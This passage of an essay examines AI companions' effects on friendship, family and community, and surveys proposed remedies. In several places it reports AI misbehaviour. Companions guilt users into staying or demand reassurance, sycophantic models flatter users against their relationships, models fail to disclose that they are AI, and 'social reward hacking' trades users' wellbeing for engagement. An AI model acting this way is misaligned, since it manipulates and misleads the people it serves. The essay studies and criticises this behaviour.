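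Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1980s, argues in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* that a chatbot can't care and can only perform empathy, because it has no stake in a conversation and takes no risk. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, add that an AI companion has no needs of its own, so its user loses the chance to care for someone. Many users would partly agree. Most of the people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) denied that AI has a will of its own, yet all of them felt loved.

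Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, reply that Aristotle's standard is too high. Two children who enjoy playing together are friends, even if neither is especially virtuous. Munn and Weijers require only that friends wish each other well and find most of their time together rewarding. Wishing someone well means aiming at their good, which doesn't require any particular feeling. A company could program an AI to do this, and the user could then be surer of the AI's intentions than of a human friend's.

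The philosopher John Danaher also defends AI friendship in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, he argues that we can't see into our friends' minds, so we judge them by what they consistently do, and that it would be arbitrary to hold a robot to a higher standard.

But we have evidence about other people beyond their behaviour. We know that a friend has a body and a life much like ours, and that nobody trained her to seem fond of us to keep us subscribed. Munn and Weijers themselves say that a con artist who befriends someone to exploit them isn't a friend, however pleasant the relationship. An AI companion's aims depend on the company that makes it, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that the company may see its users in transactional terms.

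Munn and Weijers also write that AI friendships are valuable to the degree that they are rewarding and don't replace or deter more valuable relationships. This view supports the translator's decision to have a companion, but it supports giving up her Friday dinners only if her friendships there were worth less than the one with the AI. They do think future AI could be a better friend than a human in many cases.

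Friendship may also come in degrees, as *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* proposes. The translator's companion could then be a friend in some respects, such as being good company, without being able to do everything a human friend can. That seems the most reasonable description of current AI companions.

A friend's freedom to refuse matters too. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues studied people who have relationships with general-purpose assistants. Some described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone, and disagreement made companions seem more authentic. But users can often edit a companion's instructions or memories. Knox and colleagues worry that after a quarrel, users will reset a companion to an earlier state instead of learning to make up.

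### Does friction teach people to understand others?

Friends misunderstand each other, disagree, and need help at inconvenient times. Turkle argues that people learn to understand those who differ from them by dealing with this "friction". An AI companion involves much less of this friction, so someone who prefers it may become worse at understanding other people.

Turkle worries most about children. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), a review of her book of the same name, retells her story of an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT. He sees them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. Turkle fears that children like him "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity".

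Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on apologies, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people", although friction can be productive. Anat Perry's commentary on those experiments, *In defense of social friction* (2026), argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgements and behaviour. Perry accepts that developers could design AI to support users' long-term development, but writes, in a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, that such goals "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics".

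The long-term studies haven't tested whether companion users lose social skills, and some users report the opposite. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said an AI relationship had helped them "be more social with humans". A forum user whose borderline personality disorder made talking to people exhausting wrote that conversations with a companion left more energy for human friends. These people may be right about themselves, but someone who is slowly becoming less patient might not notice.

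Not all friction is useful, either. A woman whose brother mocks her at every family meal may learn only to stay away. The translator has had 50 years of practice with people, so the argument applies much less to her than to the boy in Chicago. Still, her social skills benefit other people, such as a new colleague who is too shy to ask for help.

### Does it matter that a company controls the companion?

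Muldoon and Parke object to companies selling intimacy. Users want to become less lonely, but a company can earn more if they stay lonely and keep using the app. The researchers call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox" and describe three ways in which it can trap people:

- The app rewards users for confiding in it, so they become more attached.
- The company can change the companion's personality or add new charges without their consent, and only the user can get hurt.
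- The companion takes the place of the effort to find other people.

An investment firm has estimated that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. That increase would give companies a stronger reason to keep people talking.

A therapist also earns more if a patient keeps coming back, but has professional duties that limit how far she can exploit this. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that their account doesn't fit every user. Their objection is also to a business model, so it would have much less force against an AI companion offered by a charity.

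Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, thinks even a well-meaning provider would pose a problem. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), he argues that the norms of personal relationships depend on three conditions. What each party contributes must come from them, not from an outsider's specifications, and no outsider can rewrite how either party behaves or replace one of them while the relationship carries on as if nothing had happened. Relationships with AI companions meet none of these conditions. You can ask a friend why she has turned cold, but a user who complains to a companion made cold by an update isn't talking to the company that made the change.

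Lange argues that telling users about this arrangement doesn't solve the problem. He compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. Similarly, the translator knows who controls her companion, but she can't get an explanation from whoever changed it.

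Lange argues that parents can set a nanny's duties or dismiss her, but can't rewrite her personality. This is a reply to the possible objection that parents control a nanny's relationship with their child. Novelists can rewrite the personalities of characters whom readers love, but a novel doesn't store a reader's secrets or encourage her to rely on it.

Lange concludes that companies have a strong reason not to design companions this way, though other reasons could outweigh it. That doesn't mean the translator is making a mistake, since people often love what they could lose, and a husband can change or leave too. But the risk of loss is real. The 43 people in Lee and colleagues' survey ranked the AI company as a greater influence on their relationship than their own social circle. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users copied their companions' instructions and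 saved memories to other services.

One interviewee moved a companion to a model that ran locally. This protects a companion from a company's updates but gives the user even more control, so the companion is even less able to refuse her anything.

### What do other people lose?

The translator's friends have lost her company on Fridays, and her happiness doesn't make up for their loss. Knox and colleagues define harm to include harm to people other than the user, but they don't weigh that harm against the user's benefit.

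People can lose someone's company to an AI without being wronged. The translator's friends may miss her, but they have no right to her Fridays, whether she spends them with an AI or at choir practice. A husband has a stronger complaint, because he and his wife made promises to each other and built a life around them. A child has the strongest complaint, since a seven-year-old can't find another father if his own spends every evening with an AI companion.

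Partners react differently to AI relationships. Lee and colleagues interviewed a woman whose husband had once asked her to end hers. She told him she loved the companion in a different way and that it took nothing away from him. Another interviewee said his wife didn't mind and liked how happy the companion made him. A third told their adult children their AI use was for business. Secrecy can harm a relationship even if the companion doesn't, because the other person can't object to something they don't know about.

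### How users defend these relationships

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. One person wrote that their companion had helped them more than any therapist had, and added, "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money". The researchers used an AI model to classify the posts and found that 25.4% described a clear overall benefit and 3.0% an overall harm. About 12% mentioned reduced loneliness, 9.5% emotional dependence and 4.3% avoiding relationships with people.

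These figures can't show how companions affect a typical user. Popular posts reflect what forum members like to read, and people who had a bad experience may have left. A second AI model agreed only moderately with the first about how to classify the posts. But the posts show what these people value, and many don't see their companion as a poor copy of a person.

None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to start a romance with an AI. Several had first used AI for job applications or creative writing. About half described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they had ADHD or autism. One called the AI relationship "the most healing one" they had ever had with anyone.

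Users often have to defend their sanity. When a stranger asked whether they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot, one forum member laughed about it with their companion and turned the message into a picture. The stranger was confusing an unusual attachment with a false belief. Someone who loves a companion and knows that it is software isn't deluded, just as a reader who cries over a novel isn't. Signs of illness would include severe distress or being unable to manage daily life, and some users have these problems. The classifier found signs of losing touch with reality in 4.6% of posts.

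Some people would have no company without an AI companion, and telling them that human friendship is better doesn't help unless someone is going to visit. The forum study classified 72% of users as single, though a single person may have plenty of friends.

A stronger defence is that people don't need to justify whom they spend time with. Most people would agree that a widower who prefers his dog to his neighbours doesn't owe them an explanation. Adults are free to choose solitude, an enclosed convent or a marriage that their friends dislike. The translator should be equally free to choose her AI companion if she understands her choice and neglects nobody who depends on her.

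This is a strong argument against interfering with her choice, including through a ban, but a choice she should be free to make can still be bad for her. Using the product may also have partly caused her preference. Unlike a dog, an AI companion comes from a company that can adjust its behaviour to keep its user at home. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want an AI more while liking it less. Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people "start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". If Friday dinners began to seem tiring only after months with a companion, the translator's preference is weaker evidence of what is good for her.

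### When the AI treats someone better than people do

If a man's brother belittles him and his colleagues ignore him, he has good reason to prefer an AI companion that is kind and asks how his hospital appointment went. Knox and colleagues expect that AI may eventually offer healthier relationships than people can, which could make human relationships seem inferior or too much work. They leave open whether we should accept AI replacing nearly all human relationships if it made people feel better.

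The man has compared the companion only with the people he already knows, and he could still meet others. Kind treatment from the companion might give him the confidence to join a club, or it might make his evenings just bearable enough that he never does. Muldoon and Parke fear the second outcome, which they call "managed survival". One sign of which is happening is whether he still accepts invitations.

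How he treats the companion matters too. Knox and colleagues warn that a companion that stays friendly when insulted could teach its user that insults have no consequences. If the man shouts at it after a bad day, he may be practising his brother's habits.

### When leaving is good advice

If a woman tells an assistant that her husband takes her wages, reads her messages and hit her last week, the assistant is right to encourage her to get away from him. It would fail her if it dwelt on his point of view. Researchers who count every reply that encourages distance as a sign of isolation would classify good advice like this as harmful.

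The assistant has heard only one side, so it should give more weight to specific acts, such as "he hid my car keys so I couldn't go to work," than to conclusions, such as "he's controlling." A user can still misreport what happened, as several of the spouses in Harrison Dupré's article say their partners did.

The advice should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If the assistant suggests a confidential call to a domestic violence service and there is no abuse, the woman has lost half an hour. Wrongly telling her to end her marriage could do her and her children far more harm, and if the assistant misses real abuse, she could die. So an assistant should suggest the call even on fairly weak evidence, but be much more careful about saying the marriage is over. Leaving can increase the danger, which is another reason to involve someone who can help her plan.

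Good advice would also bring her closer to other people. Abusers often cut their victims off from friends and relatives, so contacting her sister could help undo that isolation. An assistant that encouraged her to leave her husband and then rely on it alone would still leave her isolated. The replies quoted in the Shamblin complaint had little such justification, since the quoted messages describe no abuse by his family.

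People may also leave relationships that are unhappy but not abusive. An assistant can help someone think that through, but without signs of danger it has much less reason to push them to stay or leave.

### What if many people had AI companions?

Even if every user were content, a society with many AI companions might be worse off. Knox and colleagues call this possible harm "reduced human social influence". People we have never met influence us through our friends, and AI companions could replace some of those connections.

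Suppose everyone has ten close friends, and each of those friends has ten others. Ignoring overlaps, each person has 100 friends of friends. If AI companions replace three of everyone's ten friends, that number falls to 49, because each person has seven friends with seven others each. Losing 30% of friendships removes about half of these indirect connections. If people add companions without losing friends, all 100 remain, but AI then supplies a larger share of the influence on each person.

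Knox and colleagues suggest four possible consequences. First, society's values might stop changing, because people would feel less pressure from one another to reconsider them. Many people changed their minds about homosexuality after a friend or relative came out, which an AI companion cannot do. Second, people might hear less about others' suffering and so do less to help. Third, whoever controls the companions could influence millions of users at once. For example, xAI once gave Grok an instruction that restricted its mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, the company's owner. Fourth, companions might make people more alike. A journalist who let ChatGPT make her decisions for a week found that it steered her towards common choices.

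Agreeable companions could also have the opposite effect, by encouraging each user's eccentric beliefs. Knox and colleagues doubt that the two effects would cancel out, but they present all of this as speculation. Human influence isn't always good either, since friends pass on prejudice and rumours. About 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, so any effect of companions on society as a whole is probably still small. But such an effect would be hard to detect until it was large, and individual users who were happy to stay in would not have much reason to prevent it, even if they wished that other people still went out.

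### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are factual. Researchers could find out whether companion users become worse at resolving quarrels, whether lonely people stop looking for friends once they have a companion, and whether companies' updates favour engagement over users' interests. If companions made people more patient with one another, Turkle's argument about friction would be much weaker.

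Munn and Weijers disagree with Aristotle's followers partly about what to call a friend. Both sides could agree on everything an AI companion does and still use the word differently. Whether an AI could ever really care about someone is a harder question, because we may not be able to answer it from behaviour alone.

Other disagreements are about values, such as how much a family's loss should count against a user's happiness and whether human influence is worth protecting for its own sake. The translator's case depends on whether it is good to have someone who cares about you even if you are content without one. People who think it is can reasonably believe that she has lost something, although no survey of her well-being could prove it to her.

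## Can remedies aimed at individual users protect their relationships?

Some remedies aimed at individual users are meant to change the user, through a warning, a time limit or therapy, for instance. Others change the AI so that it flatters less or suggests ringing a friend. Either kind could work as intended without changing the user's relationships. For example, a man who has fallen out with his brother might learn to distrust a chatbot's flattery and still not apologise.

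### Warning people about AI

The simplest remedy is to remind people that they are talking to software, as some legislative proposals would require. In theory, the reminder stops them from giving a chatbot's opinion as much weight as a person's. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea in their warning-label experiment, in which 2,610 people each talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The most detailed added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

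The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger banners made people slightly less trusting of the chatbot (d between −0.11 and −0.18) and slightly less inclined to use it again. But people felt just as well understood by it, were about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to repair the conflict.

The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that a warning doesn't change. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it can influence someone who recognises it as insincere.

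Given the experiment's margins of error, the shorter sycophancy warning could have had a small benefit, making people up to 0.17 standard deviations more willing to repair the conflict. Every participant talked to the sycophantic AI, so the study can't show how much the AI influenced them. If its approval made them only slightly less willing to apologise than they would have been without advice, no label could have helped much.

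Warnings worked much better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

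In the experiment on personal conflicts, warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but not its influence, whereas in the political experiments they lowered the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. One likely reason for the difference is that the political AI mostly argued against what people already thought, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their opinions. A sycophantic AI supports what users already think, so they have to doubt their own views to resist it.

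A warning that the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel might work better, because it would point to what is missing. But more detail doesn't always help. Orchinik and Rand also tried telling people which way the AI would argue, and this worked no better than the general warning.

A banner shown to someone new to a chatbot is also different from a reminder in the middle of a long attachment. Huang and colleagues checked whether 26 models disclosed that they were AI when a user seemed to be treating them as a real person. The models failed to do so in 63% of checks. Even the two with the best overall results, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, failed in 53% and 59%. Failure rates in everyday use are probably much lower, because the benchmark uses selected messages.

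Better disclosure would correct the belief that a companion is human, but many attached users already know it isn't. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year, knowing that it wasn't human. When an update made its replies more distant, the user still felt rejected and grieved for it.

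### Changing how people use AI

A break prompt interrupts a long session, which gives someone who meant to call a friend a chance to remember. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced "gentle reminders" of this kind in ChatGPT. It gives figures for the chatbot's replies, but none for whether the reminders lead people to stop chatting or to see anyone. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a notification after an hour on the app, asking whether the user wants to continue.

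Users can dismiss break prompts with a tap. A companion may also undermine them by hinting at "one more thing", the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. For the prompts to work, a company would need to make sure its characters let people leave.

Time limits are harder to ignore. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Character.AI. Since 25 November 2025, the company has also barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, although they can still use them to make videos and stories. Parents can get a weekly report of how long their child spends on the app and which characters the child talks to most. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, the teenager has to invite the parent first, so a teenager can hide a relationship with a character by not sending the invitation. But once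 a parent has access, the teenager can't remove it without the parent's confirmation.

People may spend the time freed by a limit on one app in different ways. A 15-year-old who loses her favourite Character.AI character might go out with friends or open a different chatbot. Character.AI's usage figures would look the same in both cases, so a proper test would have to measure the time she spends with friends and on other apps.

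The evidence is better for giving up AI altogether for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* found that a two-week break left people slightly less lonely. But those participants had payment and a website blocker to help them, while most people who try this will have only willpower. Someone giving up an AI husband, rather than a tool for practical work, might also feel much worse, at least at first.

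Therapy could help with whatever makes human contact difficult. Suppose a man uses an AI companion to rehearse every awkward conversation, then avoids having the real one. A therapist might help him choose a conversation to have with a colleague, then discuss how it went. Evidence that therapy relieves social anxiety makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that therapy would weaken his attachment to the companion. To test that, a trial would need to recruit people who depend on a companion and measure both their use of it and their contact with others.

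Users can also choose a less flattering style if a product offers one. The three-week study of sycophantic and neutral AIs suggests that this could help a little. But when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, most preferred the sycophantic AI. These people were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. A setting labelled "neutral" may also still flatter users, since models can do so without being instructed to.

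### Training the AI to flatter less

Changing the AI avoids relying on each user to be vigilant. Anthropic began by looking for what made Claude give in to users. In 21% of conversations about relationships, people disputed Claude's replies, either by criticising its first assessment or by supplying a lot of one-sided detail. The average in other areas of guidance was 15%. The company invented relationship dilemmas based on these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each one, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

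Anthropic then had the new models continue conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

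Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't attribute all of the improvement to the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models. A version of Claude graded the test, so it could have missed kinds of flattery that Claude models don't recognise.

Halving sycophancy would probably benefit the average user's relationships only slightly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues designed their sycophantic AI to affirm people every time. Social satisfaction differed by 0.19 points on a 7-point scale between users of that AI and users of the neutral one. If the effect is proportional to the amount of sycophancy, cutting the rate from 25% to 12.5% would raise satisfaction by an eighth of that difference, or about 0.02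 points. The cut could still matter a great deal to the few people whose chatbot regularly agrees that their family is against them.

### Secure replies and suggestions to contact a friend

Psychologists call people securely attached when they are comfortable with both closeness and time apart. An AI companion can't be securely attached, but it can reply like a friend who is. If a user mentions going out, it can wish her a good evening without asking when she'll be back or whether she still loves it.

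People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) often felt pressure to comfort their AI companion and to stay in the relationship or come back to it. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Another woman told her companion that her parents didn't support her going to a concert, and it replied that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her.

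De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment showed that undemanding replies make it easier to leave a conversation. In the four-week British trial, people with colder versions of the AI were less sad when conversations ended, but their social health was no better. Making an AI less clingy seems to weaken users' attachment to it, but may not lead them back to their friends.

A more direct approach is to suggest that the user contact someone. In 2025, OpenAI revised ChatGPT's written principles to say explicitly that it should support and respect users' relationships with other people. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, defining it as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The estimate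 is rough because a detector sensitive enough to find rare cases also flags some people who are fine.

OpenAI reported three measures of improvement after updating GPT-5 in October 2025:

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of its rules |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
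| Automatic grading of difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies followed the rules, up from 50% |

The comparisons use different models and conversations, so the numbers needn't match. But the improvement was smallest when people did the rating, which is a reason not to rely on the automatic score alone. Clinicians also disagreed fairly often, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests. All three measures cover only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether users then contacted a friend.

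OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to reply when a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the example, ChatGPT says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier.

That question could reveal something useful, such as a fear of being judged, but it also keeps the conversation going. The reply includes no question about whether the user misses anyone. It also describes ChatGPT as "really glad" that the user enjoys talking to it, which would probably break Huang and colleagues' rule against presenting an AI as having feelings. Even organisations that want to prevent dependence can disagree about what a good reply looks like.

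OpenAI's rules have since become more specific. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users believed to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in OpenAI's tests for teenagers. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

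Long conversations are a particular concern because attached users are likely to have them. In 2025 OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. That October it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations involving self-harm and suicide. The figure did not cover emotional reliance.

### Three replies to a complaint about a sister

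Suppose a woman has recently moved to a city where she knows hardly anyone, and her sister has just cancelled a visit for the second time. The woman tells an assistant about it and adds, "She only ever thinks about herself." The assistant could reply in at least three ways.

| Style | Reply | What it does to the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | "You have every right to be hurt. You make all the effort and she keeps letting you down." | Supports a harsh judgement after hearing one side |
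| Neutral | "That's disappointing. Did she give a reason, and was it the same one as last time?" | Leaves open why the sister cancelled |
| Redirecting | "It sounds as if you were really looking forward to seeing her. Could you ring her tonight and tell her that?" | Gives the sister a chance to explain |

The affirming reply will probably feel best, but it may make her less likely to ring. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, sycophantic replies led participants to expect that talking to someone close to them would take more effort. The researchers also found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice.

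The neutral reply might remind her that her nephew was ill both times. But she could answer the question, feel a bit better and go to bed without contacting anyone. Cheng and colleagues found that some people take a neutral reply as agreement.

The redirecting reply is the only one in which the assistant suggests that the sisters speak. Whether this helps depends on how the call goes. The sister might apologise and suggest another weekend, or she might snap that some people have children to look after. The woman might also feel that the assistant is trying to get rid of her. And if her sister has spent years humiliating her, suggesting a call could be bad advice.

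The assistant can use more than one style in a conversation. It could acknowledge that she is disappointed, ask what happened, and suggest a call once it has some reason to think one would be safe. It might also help her decide how to begin, for example with "I was sad you couldn't come" instead of "You always do this". This seems better than any of the three replies alone, but that is a judgement about good advice, not a trial result.

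### What would the user endorse over time?

These remedies need a standard for what an AI should try to achieve. An assistant that just gives people what they want will often flatter them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. AI alignment usually means making a system pursue people's goals and using their feedback to correct it. This works best if those goals don't change, but in a long relationship the AI can change both what its user wants and how the user judges its replies.

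Suppose the woman with the unreliable sister starts out wanting to see more of her family. After six months of evenings talking to a sympathetic AI, she wants only to be left alone with it, and she rates every conversation five stars. The system is doing very well if judged by her current wishes, but under socioaffective alignment, its effect on those wishes would also matter.

Kirk and colleagues call one way of failing this test "social reward hacking". In reward hacking, an AI earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. A companion could use affection or flattery to get longer chats and better ratings while harming its user's long-term well-being. Like clingy replies, this could emerge from training without anyone intending it.

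The proposal draws on a psychological theory in which people need competence (being able to do things and change their situation), autonomy (making choices that are their own) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Each need comes with a dilemma:

- Should an AI satisfy what its user wants now, or challenge the user for the sake of later growth?
- How can someone's choices remain their own when the AI is shaping their preferences?
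- How should the value of an AI companion be balanced against the need for human connection?

The researchers would like systems to flag worrying patterns early and help users notice dynamics they wouldn't endorse if they saw them clearly. For example, a companion could ask a new user what she wants from it, and record that she hopes to keep seeing her friends on Fridays. Three months later, it could point out that she has spent the last five Fridays chatting with it and ask whether she is happy with that. It could also add a little friction, for instance by encouraging her to draft a difficult message herself before it offers to help.

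This is a research agenda, not a tested remedy, and it doesn't settle the hard question of whose endorsement counts. A user might be content in December with a life that would have appalled her when she joined in January. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes of mind are difficult to tell from undue influence. Regularly asking her whether she endorses how she lives would at least produce a record, but the AI could influence her answers too. A company that decided for her what she would "really" endorse could become overbearing.

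The proposal also deals mainly with conflicts within one person. Kirk and colleagues largely leave conflicts between people to a separate, wider analysis, which they consider equally necessary. Under the test, a user's sister matters to the extent that the user, on reflection, wants her in their life.

### Are these remedies enough?

Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study wanted the sycophantic AI, so a remedy that depends on users asking for less flattery will miss many of them. The researchers conclude that user-side measures alone are unlikely to be enough. Developers can make a less flattering model the default, which protects people who never open the settings. But some users will argue with the model until it agrees with them, and others will switch to a more agreeable competing product.

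That may drive away fewer customers than developers fear. About 45% of the participants preferred a neutral or challenging AI, and people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots. People may also judge an adviser differently after a year, once they have seen how its advice turned out.

Companies' incentives are a bigger problem. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking of a companion that is always there and never criticises its user, "how can you not fall in love with that?" A company that sells such a product has little reason to weaken the attachment. OpenAI has published a commitment to optimise ChatGPT's responses for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The promise is useful, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

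Companies do sometimes act against a product that pleases people. OpenAI released an overly agreeable update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In outside tests by Huang and colleagues, the lowest rate of rule-breaking found in any model fell from 27.2% for one released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released that September. So improvement is possible despite commercial pressure, at least for general-purpose assistants, which can earn money from people who use them for work. An app that sells only companionship has more to lose from making its product less pleasing.

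Improvements can also be uneven. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.7's in the same test. Companies can reduce the risk for one group but not another. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers didn't change the design features that make people dependent, which also affect adults. She also worried about how suddenly cutting off young people who had become attached would affect them.

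Redirection has a different weakness, because some people have nobody to call. One person in Nguyen and colleagues' study told a companion that they felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Telling this person to talk to a friend could make them feel worse. Only 22% of the people who asked Claude for personal guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from people or other sources, though many others may have had support without saying so. Some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

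An assistant can do more for people who have no friend to turn to than suggest they talk to one. It could help someone get back in touch with an old colleague, find a nearby walking group, or practise what to say at the first meeting. It should stay friendly while doing so, since the user who grieved after an update lost a companion's warmth without gaining anyone else's. But there may be no walking group nearby, and an assistant can't make a group's members welcoming.

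Finally, the sister in the example doesn't know the conversation took place, so she can't mention that her son was in hospital. The assistant can partly make up for this by asking the user what she might say, declining to judge her, and suggesting that the user ask her. A human friend who hears one side of a quarrel has the same problem, although a friend may have met the sister and might ring her.

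The user's sister could consult her own chatbot, but that might not help, since Klem and Peters found that some chatbots often tell both people in a conflict that they are right. The company can't ask her for her side without betraying the user's confidence. The sisters could talk to an assistant together, so that each could correct the other's account, but they would first have to be on speaking terms.

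## Can remedies aimed at families, groups and communities do better?

A remedy that changes one user or one chatbot reaches only one side of a relationship. Suppose the woman whose sister cancelled a visit follows good advice and rings her. If the sister now confides in ChatGPT, the woman may still hear from her less than before. An associational remedy would aim to strengthen the relationship itself, for example through a monthly lunch for both sisters at their parents' house.

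The case for such remedies starts from the fact that contact needs two people. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when someone turns from friends to an AI companion, the friends lose company and support too. Unlike a phone call, a companion can occupy someone's attention without keeping anybody else company.

### What one person's withdrawal costs the others

Suppose ten friends each start two contacts a week, such as a call or a coffee, and spread them evenly over the other nine. Each friend also receives two, so each has four contacts a week. Then five of them take up AI companions and each start only one contact a week.

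The other five still start two contacts a week. But each now receives 2/9 of a contact a week from each of the four other friends who haven't changed their habits, and 1/9 from each of the five companion users, or about 1.4 in total ((4 × 2/9) + (5 × 1/9) = 13/9). Their weekly contacts fall from 4 to about 3.4, while the companion users' fall to about 2.6. The people who changed nothing account for 28% of the lost contact, and a study that surveyed only companion users would miss it.

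Suppose one of the five companion users reads about this and goes back to starting two contacts a week. Her total rises to about 3.6 contacts a week, short of the original 4, because the other four companion users still contact her half as often as before. A remedy aimed only at her can't restore those missing contacts.

The example leaves out how people react. The five friends without companions could make up their own loss by each starting about 2.4 contacts a week instead of 2. Or they could feel rebuffed and start fewer, which would spread the loss. No study has measured which reaction is more common, and *Living with AI Companions* surveyed only users, so its argument about their friends isn't based on data from those friends.

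Interviews give some idea of what the people around a user lose. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a young woman who became less interested in talking to her boyfriend after talking to her AI companion. Another participant had grown used to constant validation and felt less able to comfort other people. Her friends might see her as often as before but get less support from her, and a count of contacts wouldn't show that.

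If many people withdrew from social life, whole communities could suffer. *Living with AI Companions* draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that taking part in social life sustains the networks and trust that communities rely on. Reisman (2026) concludes in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* that AI must be "pro-community" as well as "pro-individual".

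Sabrina Schaeffer is more optimistic in R Street Institute's *AI Can't Linger Over Dinner* (2026), arguing that Americans have rebuilt their social lives after wars, waves of immigration and industrial revolutions, so AI is unlikely to undo them. Her examples include 18th-century mutual improvement societies and 19th-century lyceums, which spread "useful knowledge". But people had to found those societies, so her history is a better argument for forming new associations than for waiting for social life to recover.

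### AI for several people at once

Most software serves one person at a time. Knox and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which can't recommend videos for several people watching together. One remedy is to build AI that works at least as well for people using it together as for someone using it alone.

ChatGPT has had group chats since November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), up to 20 people can share a conversation, and the model replies or stays quiet depending on the context. OpenAI suggests using group chats to plan a trip, design a garden or settle a friendly debate.

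If the two sisters shared a chat, both would read the same reply, so ChatGPT couldn't privately tell each of them she was right. But it might still favour whichever sister typed more.

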